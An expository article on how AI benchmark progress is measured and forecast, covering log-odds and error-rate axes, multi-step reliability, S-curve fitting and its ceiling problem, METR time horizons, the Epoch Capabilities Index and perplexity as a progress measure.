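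An error-rate axis plots failures, usually on a logarithmic scale, so that each halving of the error rate covers the same distance. Going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy halves the errors, while going from 50 to 51 removes only one in 50. Near 100 percent accuracy, a curve looks almost the same on this axis as it does in log-odds, but near zero the two differ. Going from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.70 in log-odds, the same as going from 98 to 99, but removes only about 1 percent of the errors. The error-rate axis therefore leaves the flat start of the curve almost unchanged, which helps explain why Wei found that emergent jumps kept their shape on a logarithmic error axis.

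Both alternatives also stretch the top of the scale, where chance and faulty questions make gains hardest to measure. Each of the three axes reflects a choice about which gains count as equal, so none is neutral. The best one depends partly on what people want to use the models for.

### When the last few points matter most

On a long task, going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy per step can matter more than going from 50 to 80. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how many steps a model can complete in a row with a given chance of success s. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps is:

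*length = ln(s) / ln(p)*

A model with 90 percent accuracy per step has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 98 percent accuracy, that length rises to about 34 steps, at 99 percent to 69, and at 99.9 percent to 693. When accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so error rate is the natural axis for showing how long a task a model can complete.

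Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words from the list one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still having made no mistakes by turn 15.

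Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the more mistakes the models made later, and using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected.

They then measured how many steps leading reasoning models could complete in one reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the independence formula, those lengths correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent. On a benchmark of single steps, the three models would have saturated scores less than 0.2 percentage points apart, even though GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

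The formula is only a rough guide to real work, because models can sometimes correct their mistakes and some mistakes do no harm. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the failures.

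Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy depends on how reliability is measured. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Their overall score combines how consistent a model's results are, how well it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, and how accurately it judges its chance of success. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of web browsing and other general assistance.

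That finding needs careful reading because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always fails a task gets a perfect 1, and its score drops to 0 if it starts succeeding half the time, although most users would consider that an improvement.

Pass^k counts only successes and gives a more favourable picture of recent models. On the 507 business tasks, GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt score was 58.3 percent, 12 points above GPT-5.2's. Its pass^20 was 46.9 percent, against GPT-5.2's 11.8 percent, so by this measure reliability improved much more than accuracy. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent. These results come from one benchmark, and models can do worse on other kinds of work. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage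 data analysis, 11 of 13 models did not get any task right on all three attempts. Failures there tended to recur, so retrying would not have helped much.

How much this matters depends on who or what checks the results. If a program can verify each answer, one success in 20 attempts may be enough, and pass@k is the relevant score. If a person reviews the work, an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time can still save effort. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the same success rate could be unacceptable in a system that acts without review, especially if its failures are unpredictable.

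Safety-critical industries require failure rates far below what an ordinary benchmark can measure. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. A system that fails 4 percent of the time would have to halve its failure rate 12 times to meet that standard. A 500-task benchmark could measure only the first few of those halvings, since a system that failed 0.6 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score.

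## Fitting S-curves and forecasting from them

Some researchers fit S-curves to the benchmark scores of small models to predict how accurate a larger one will be. Others fit them to the record scores on a test to predict when AI will master it. Short-range forecasts of both kinds have often been fairly accurate. Forecasts of where a curve will level off are much less reliable, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

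### Predicting accuracy from compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Training loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so developers can train a few small models and extend the trend to a large one. Accuracy is harder to extend, because it may stay at the floor for a long time before it climbs. A common solution is to assume that accuracy follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute:

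*log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(compute)*

If b = 1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Accuracy that starts at 10 percent would rise to 23, 45 and then 69 percent over three successive tenfold increases.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step version. Meta's researchers first fitted a straight line relating compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answers on a benchmark, which measures how much probability a model gives them. They then fitted an S-curve relating log-likelihood to accuracy. To forecast the score of the largest Llama 3 model, they read its expected log-likelihood off the line and converted that to accuracy with the S-curve. For the S-curve, they added results from the older Llama 2 models, some of which had used more compute than the small test models. Without the Llama 2 results, the upper part of the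 curve might have had no data points.

Owen (2024) fitted S-curves of accuracy against compute, using published models from several families. But some developers get much more ability than others out of the same compute, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure of general ability. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU, then looked for the few weighted combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. The main combination accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97 percent. Within each family, the main combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

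Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-curves relating these three combinations to accuracy on harder tasks. They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, they could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply. They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up well.

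The method doesn't predict how capable next year's models will be, because it needs a new model's scores on the standard tests to predict its other scores. The curves also assume a ceiling of 100 percent instead of estimating one.

### How well the compute forecasts hold up

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent) as training loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was noisy or had no trend.

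Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted S-shaped jumps as failures because such jumps are hard to extrapolate, so the 39 percent is not a success rate for S-curves. But an S-curve that can only rise would also fail on tasks where accuracy falls or changes direction.

Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On one test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text researchers used to measure loss. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that loss corresponds to ability across many changes in model design as long as the training data stay the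 same.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how far it extends beyond the fitted data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy directly from compute with an average error below three percentage points, for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested forecasts from the first 80,000 steps of training to step 1.4 million, a span of about 18 times the compute. For one 7-billion-parameter model, an S-curve for ARC Challenge had a typical error of about seven points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts useful up to a roughly hundredfold gap in compute,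 beyond which the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. These studies used different models and error measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Small models that all score near zero are a poor basis for a forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) describes a way around this. The researchers give models hints of varying strength, fit one S-shaped formula relating score to both compute and hint strength, and use it to predict how larger models will score without hints. The formula fitted the existing data closely, but that is easier than forecasting well.

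A curve can also go out of date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high the best models can score with a given amount of compute. They fitted S-curves meant to lie above 98 percent of openly available models, then checked each curve against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98 percent.

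This result is weaker than it may seem, because a curve that was far too high would have 100 percent of models below it and still miss the target by only two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that also penalizes curves for being too high. On that measure, the S-curves did about a fifth better than a flat line that ignored compute.

The clearest failure was on a set of hard mathematics problems, where the estimated limit kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, it was 3 percent at the start of the data and 94 percent at the end. Developers had found much better ways to train models of the same size, and a curve based on compute alone could not predict that.

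### Forecasts of record scores

Forecasts based on dates include such improvements in principle, because a record can rise through more compute, better methods or both. Several groups have published forecasts of this kind and later scored them.

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts commissioned from a group of forecasters. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected about 12 percent in 2022, 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. The actual score was 50 percent in 2022 and had reached 90 percent by June 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024).

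The forecasters predicted a plausible S-curve, but it was too slow. In log-odds, their forecast rose by 0.5 to 0.9 a year, which is close to a straight line. The actual gain in the first year was 2.6, more than four times their forecast for that year.

The same forecasters made the MMLU prediction that Chinchilla beat by about 15 months. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four benchmarks in the exercise, a test of whether image classifiers could correctly label deliberately altered pictures.

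Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. In July 2022 he registered new forecasts for the following summer. This time both results fell near the middle of the predicted range, with MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th.

For 2025, Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people predicted the best results by the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
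|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Measured in log-odds, scores on Cybench rose about twice as much as forecasters expected, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about half as much as expected.

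Some respondents predicted a high score on SWE-bench Verified because benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Their reasoning was sound but their forecast was slightly early, since the record passed 88 percent within months of the deadline. On Cybench, some forecasters relied on a general sense that the test was hard instead of extending its trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

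On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline, and the highest possible average is about 1.82. Some people predicted scores above that, apparently without considering that there was a maximum.

The respondents were not typical of AI experts. Most found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of its organiser, AI Digest. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this soonest forecast higher benchmark scores, but no more accurately than the others.

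The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Revenue has no ceiling, so a forecast of it can be too low by any amount, while a forecast of 88 percent on a benchmark can be at most 12 points too low.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A logistic curve with an unknown ceiling has three parameters:

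*score = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

M is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the time of the midpoint, when the score is half of M. Long before the midpoint, the score is almost exactly exponential:

*score ≈ M × e^(−r × t₀) × e^(r × t)*

The ceiling and the midpoint affect this early stretch only through the product M × e^(−r × t₀). If r = 1, halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint 0.69 years earlier leaves the product unchanged. Models can therefore have the same early scores on a test they will eventually master as on one where they will stall at 50 percent.

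The first two curves below have r = 1. The third has a ceiling of 100 percent but grows more slowly, with r = 0.87 and a midpoint at 5.5 years.

| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint 5 | Ceiling 50, midpoint 4.31 | Ceiling 100, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 6 | 73.1% | 42.2% | 60.6% |
| 8 | 95.3% | 48.8% | 89.8% |

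In year 2, the first two curves are 0.2 percentage points apart, less than half a question on GPQA Diamond. By year 4 the gap is almost six points. That would be enough to tell them apart if the growth rate were known, but in practice it has to be estimated from the same data. The second and third curves stay within about half a point of each other through year 4, when the second has almost reached its midpoint. By year 6 they are 18 points apart.

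The ceiling becomes visible only as the score falls behind exponential growth. On a logistic curve, the score falls short of the exponential value by a fraction equal to the score divided by the ceiling. At a score of 5 percent, the shortfall is 5 percent if the ceiling is 100 percent and 10 percent if the ceiling is 50 percent. Noise can easily hide a difference that small.

The physicist Theodore Modis estimated in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of these curves to historical data. For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), he and Alain Debecker fitted some 35,000 S-curves to artificial data and tabulated how the uncertainty in each parameter depended on the noise and on how much of the curve was visible. Their rule of thumb applies only if the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each point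 is accurate to within 10 percent.

The same ambiguity appears in AI training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned rewards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the success rate as compute grows and estimates the ceiling from the data.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this kind of curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. They trained one model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming, and fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps. Both fitted extremely well and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line.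 The other model's average score levelled off, as the S-curve predicted, while the straight line increasingly overestimated it.

Cheng and colleagues also proved that, under simplified assumptions, both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit over that range therefore isn't evidence of a ceiling.

A stable estimate of an S-curve's ceiling can still be wrong. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted S-curves to the share of training theorems a model had proved, and the estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1 percent when the researchers randomly dropped half the data points. They still treated the ceiling as a supplement to long training runs, because nobody can observe its true value. Dropping points can show whether a few of them dominate the fit, but every refit assumes that the curve is an S.

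### What a known ceiling adds

On most benchmarks, a forecaster can assume a ceiling of 100 percent, or slightly less if some questions are faulty. The forecaster then has to estimate only the growth rate and the midpoint, so two well-separated scores are enough to draw a straight line in log-odds and predict when the test will saturate.

SWE-bench Verified shows that such a date can be useful but fragile. In the year to August 2025, the record score rose by 1.79 in log-odds to 74.9 percent. At that rate, it would have reached 95 percent around September 2026, but it did so by July.

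Progress in between was less regular. The same line gave about 88 percent for February 2026, but the record then was 80.9 percent. A new line drawn that month from only the previous six months of progress would have reached 95 percent in the spring of 2028, almost two years too late.

Assuming the wrong ceiling can also produce a precise date for something that will never happen. In the table above, suppose the true ceiling is 50 percent but a forecaster assumes 100. Fitting the scores from years 2 and 4 would then give the third curve, which reaches 95 percent just before year 9, even though the real score would never pass 50.

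Even a correctly estimated ceiling describes the test, not the limit of ability. Suppose ability starts at zero and rises by one unit a year, and accuracy on two tests follows logistic curves with midpoints at 5 and 10 units. Accuracy passes 95 percent around year 8 on the first test and around year 13 on the second. If ability stopped rising at 8 units, the first test's curve would look much the same, levelling off at 95 percent. Only the second test's scores, which would stay at 12 percent, would suggest that progress had ended.

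### Exponential or S-curve?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no ceiling, so forecasts of it avoid this problem. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but the early part of an S-curve would fit about as well.

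Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The fitted curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

That comparison favours the S-curve because, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, it has an extra parameter and was judged on the same data used to fit it. METR's curve was also fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve was fitted to minimize errors in the horizon itself, the measure used to calculate the figures of 27 and 340.

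The difference matters because the horizons cover a wide range. Suppose a curve predicts 4 minutes for an early model with a horizon of 2 minutes, and 170 minutes for a later model with a horizon of 160. The squared errors are 4 and 100, so a fit to the raw numbers would mostly reduce the later error. On a logarithmic scale, the early prediction is much worse, because it is off by a factor of two and the later one by only 6 percent. A fit to raw horizons therefore depends mainly on the last few models, where a brief slowdown can easily look like the start of a plateau.

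Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They modelled the horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason before answering, each following its own S-curve. They estimated that the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

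They proved that a product of several such curves grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. The growth rate drops each time one technology matures, so sustained exponential growth requires a steady supply of new technologies. Ge and colleagues say that no one can tell from the data whether another breakthrough is coming, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. *Position*, the version for the ICML machine learning conference, claims more confidently in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still gives the aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not offering a rigorous forecast.

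Astral Codex Ten reports that the next AI model released after the analysis exceeded the projected plateau. The essay compares this to the United Nations' birth-rate projections, in which the UN kept predicting that a decline was about to level off.

This result is strong evidence against the curve that Ge and colleagues drew, but weaker evidence against S-curves in general, because someone could add the new model to the data and fit another S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. The two-technology model is also harder to test, because its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, and METR's published chart ended in May with Claude Mythos.

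If nobody understands what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One version of this rule is:

*chance of lasting at least t more years = T / (T + t)*

Here T is the age of the trend. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, T was seven years when the essay appeared in 2026. That gives an even chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years, and a 22 percent chance that it ends within two.

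The answer depends heavily on what counts as one trend. If the trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, T was about 20 months, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to about 55 percent. The rule therefore can't settle the argument with Ge and colleagues, who treat reasoning as a separate technology with its own S-curve.

The measurements are also less exact than the fitted curves may make them look. In a January 2026 note for METR, a main contributor to the time-horizon study warned that many people overstate the precision of its estimates. Errors in the newest points matter most because those points largely determine whether a fitted curve bends.

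The choice of scale also affects the answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They didn't dispute the exponential growth in task length, but they found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even on a scale with no ceiling, steady exponential growth in task length could reflect uneven growth in the difficulty of what models can do.

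## Putting many benchmarks on one scale without a ceiling

A model that gets every question right on one test can still fail most of a harder one. If some models take both tests, researchers can estimate how much harder the second test is and place all the models on one scale, even those that have no test in common. This scale has no built-in maximum, but its unit depends partly on the choice of formula, so the same results can look linear under one formula and exponential under another.

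### Linking two tests

Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test and a new model scores 88 percent on a hard one. You can't tell from those two scores how far apart the models are. But you can compare them through a third model that takes both tests and scores 88 percent on the easy one and 12 percent on the hard one.

If accuracy is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty, a score of 88 percent puts a model two units above a test, and 12 percent puts it two units below. The third model is therefore two units above the easy test and two below the hard one, so the tests are four units apart. If the easy test is at 0, the old model is also at 0 and the new model is at 6.

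Errors in the link affect every model beyond it. If luck had raised the third model's score on the hard test from 12 to 20 percent, the tests would seem only 3.4 units apart. The new model would drop from 6 to 5.4, although its own answers hadn't changed. This error tends to shrink as more models take both tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index links dozens of benchmarks in this way. For the original version, Epoch AI collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from its own tests, which it ran consistently, and others from outside sources whose prompts and software varied. Epoch AI left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to link the benchmarks.

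The index uses the item response formula, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

A program estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. It adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces newer models to score higher.

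The scores don't determine where the scale's zero is or how big its unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI originally fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1 scored 2.28 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The current scale instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Since the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

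The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It also uses a new statistical method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Each AI model except the two that define the scale gets a range of plausible values. In November 2025 Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of about 152 to 158.

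### The trend and its break

In the original data, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the current scale, the frontier improves by 16.6 points a year, according to an Epoch AI figure that Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a forum post from November 2026. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take a little over 14 months.

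Progress seems to have become almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and the slope rose from 0.35 units a year before the break to 0.69 after it. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived.

Epoch AI also tested its method on simulated data. The method usually detected a doubling of the simulated pace within two or three months, but when the pace never changed, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. A single break in one real series is therefore fairly weak evidence of an acceleration.

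The break may also not have been industry-wide. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have gotten the same one-time boost, at different times, from training models to reason. If so, the line through the record scores combines two companies' histories, and a second bend in it needn't mean that AI progress as a whole has sped up twice.

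### METR's time horizon

METR's scale rates tasks by how long people take to complete them. METR pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours.) Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

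AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve relating each model's success to the logarithm of the human time:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on 15-minute tasks and a 20 percent chance on four-hour tasks.

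The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a horizon of 60 minutes may finish much sooner. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need for the same work in a regular job, because the people it tests know less about the background to each task.

In January 2026 METR released a revised task suite. With the new suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, almost the same as before. For the period since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. However, the newer estimate is just within the older one's wide uncertainty range.

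### When the tasks run out

h has no upper limit, but METR can measure it well only if the model fails some of the tasks. Suppose a suite's 20 longest tasks each take people eight hours, and β is known to be 1. The model's odds of success on each one then equal h divided by eight hours.

| Long tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 8 hours |
| 11 of 20 | 9.8 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 72 hours |
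| 19 of 20 | 152 hours |
| 20 of 20 | no finite estimate |

One more success raises the estimate by about a fifth in the middle of the range, but more than doubles it near the top, where the estimate is far beyond any task in the suite.

METR has already run into this problem. Its uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". At one doubling every 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) considered even the revised suite nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities METR tracks were also "getting harder to measure".

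The Epoch index has the same weakness. Its formula gives no finite capability for a model that scores 100 percent on every benchmark. Epoch AI therefore treats a perfect score as 99.9 percent and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent. On very new benchmarks, almost every model may score near zero, which makes the test's difficulty hard to estimate. Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for such tests are probably too high.

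Linking tests therefore removes the ceiling from the scale but not from the tests. Someone still has to keep writing harder ones.

### Averages of percentages

A simpler method is to average the percentages, as Artificial Analysis does with its Intelligence Index. An average doesn't depend on any theory of ability, and anyone with the component scores can check it. But it can't pass 100, and it moves more slowly as its components saturate.

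Suppose an index averages three tests that have logistic curves with midpoints at 0, 3 and 6 units of ability. A model with an ability of 6 scores 99.8, 95.3 and 50 percent, for an average of about 82. The easiest test no longer separates the best models, so the publisher replaces it with one whose midpoint is 9. The same model scores 4.7 percent on the new test, and its average drops to 50.

Scores from before and after the change are comparable only if the publisher recalculates the old ones. Artificial Analysis has had to make such changes, and GPQA Diamond is now one of its legacy tests. On a linked scale, the model would stay at about 6 despite the low score, because the formula adjusts for the difficulty of the new test.

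Averages also depend on how much weight each test gets. In its indexes for fields such as law or health care, Artificial Analysis weights each capability by how often real tasks in the field require it, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Because the weights reflect real work, an employer might care more about such an index than about latent ability, although its ceiling of 100 still makes it a poor guide to long-run trends.

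### Perplexity

Perplexity, which doesn't depend on test questions, measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token. To calculate it, researchers give the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, they then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results.

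If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, the average of their negative natural logs would be about 0.77. This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the figures for its own models. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors, and that companies should adopt perplexity as a shared measure. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability the models gave the correct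 next token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from about 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the OpenAI data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

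The acceleration therefore appears at dates almost two years apart on two measures that have no percentage ceiling. They differ because perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to reason and complete tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 39 to 93 percent.

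Anthropic replied in December with figures of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argues that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. These examples from the reply, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

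| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but it scored 12 points below o3 on the index. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and added many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

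Kaplan also warns that companies could change the loss by adjusting the training setup or the format of the test text. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Models also split text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

Ivanov tested how much ability can rise while perplexity stays the same, using 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for differences in tokens, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models. The type of text, such as code or web pages, made little difference, which weakens the objection that OpenAI had measured perplexity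 only on code.

Perplexity also has a limit, but at the bottom of the scale. Log-perplexity can't fall below zero, and even a perfect model would stay above zero by some unknown amount, because some of any text is unpredictable. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59 percent of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value were 0.6, but only a third if it were 0.3.

### Straight line or exponential

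The most basic objection applies to any scale of ability that researchers infer from right and wrong answers. Suppose ability x rises by one unit a year, and the chance of solving an item of difficulty b is:

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))*

Now replace every ability x with X = e^x and every difficulty b with B = e^b. The formula becomes:

*P = 1 / (1 + (B / X)^a)*

Every predicted answer stays the same, but the straight line has become an exponential. This is how it looks for an item with a = 1 and b = 3, for which B is about 20:

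| Year | Ability x | Rescaled ability X | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 148.4 | 88.1% |

No amount of data could show which of the two ability columns is right, because both fit any set of answers equally well. Other rescalings that keep models in the same order would turn the straight line into a slowdown.

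The two best-known charts of AI progress differ in much the same way. The Epoch index uses the first formula. METR uses the second, with the time horizon as X and the human time as B. Epoch AI found that capability on its original scale predicts the time horizon fairly well:

*time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)*

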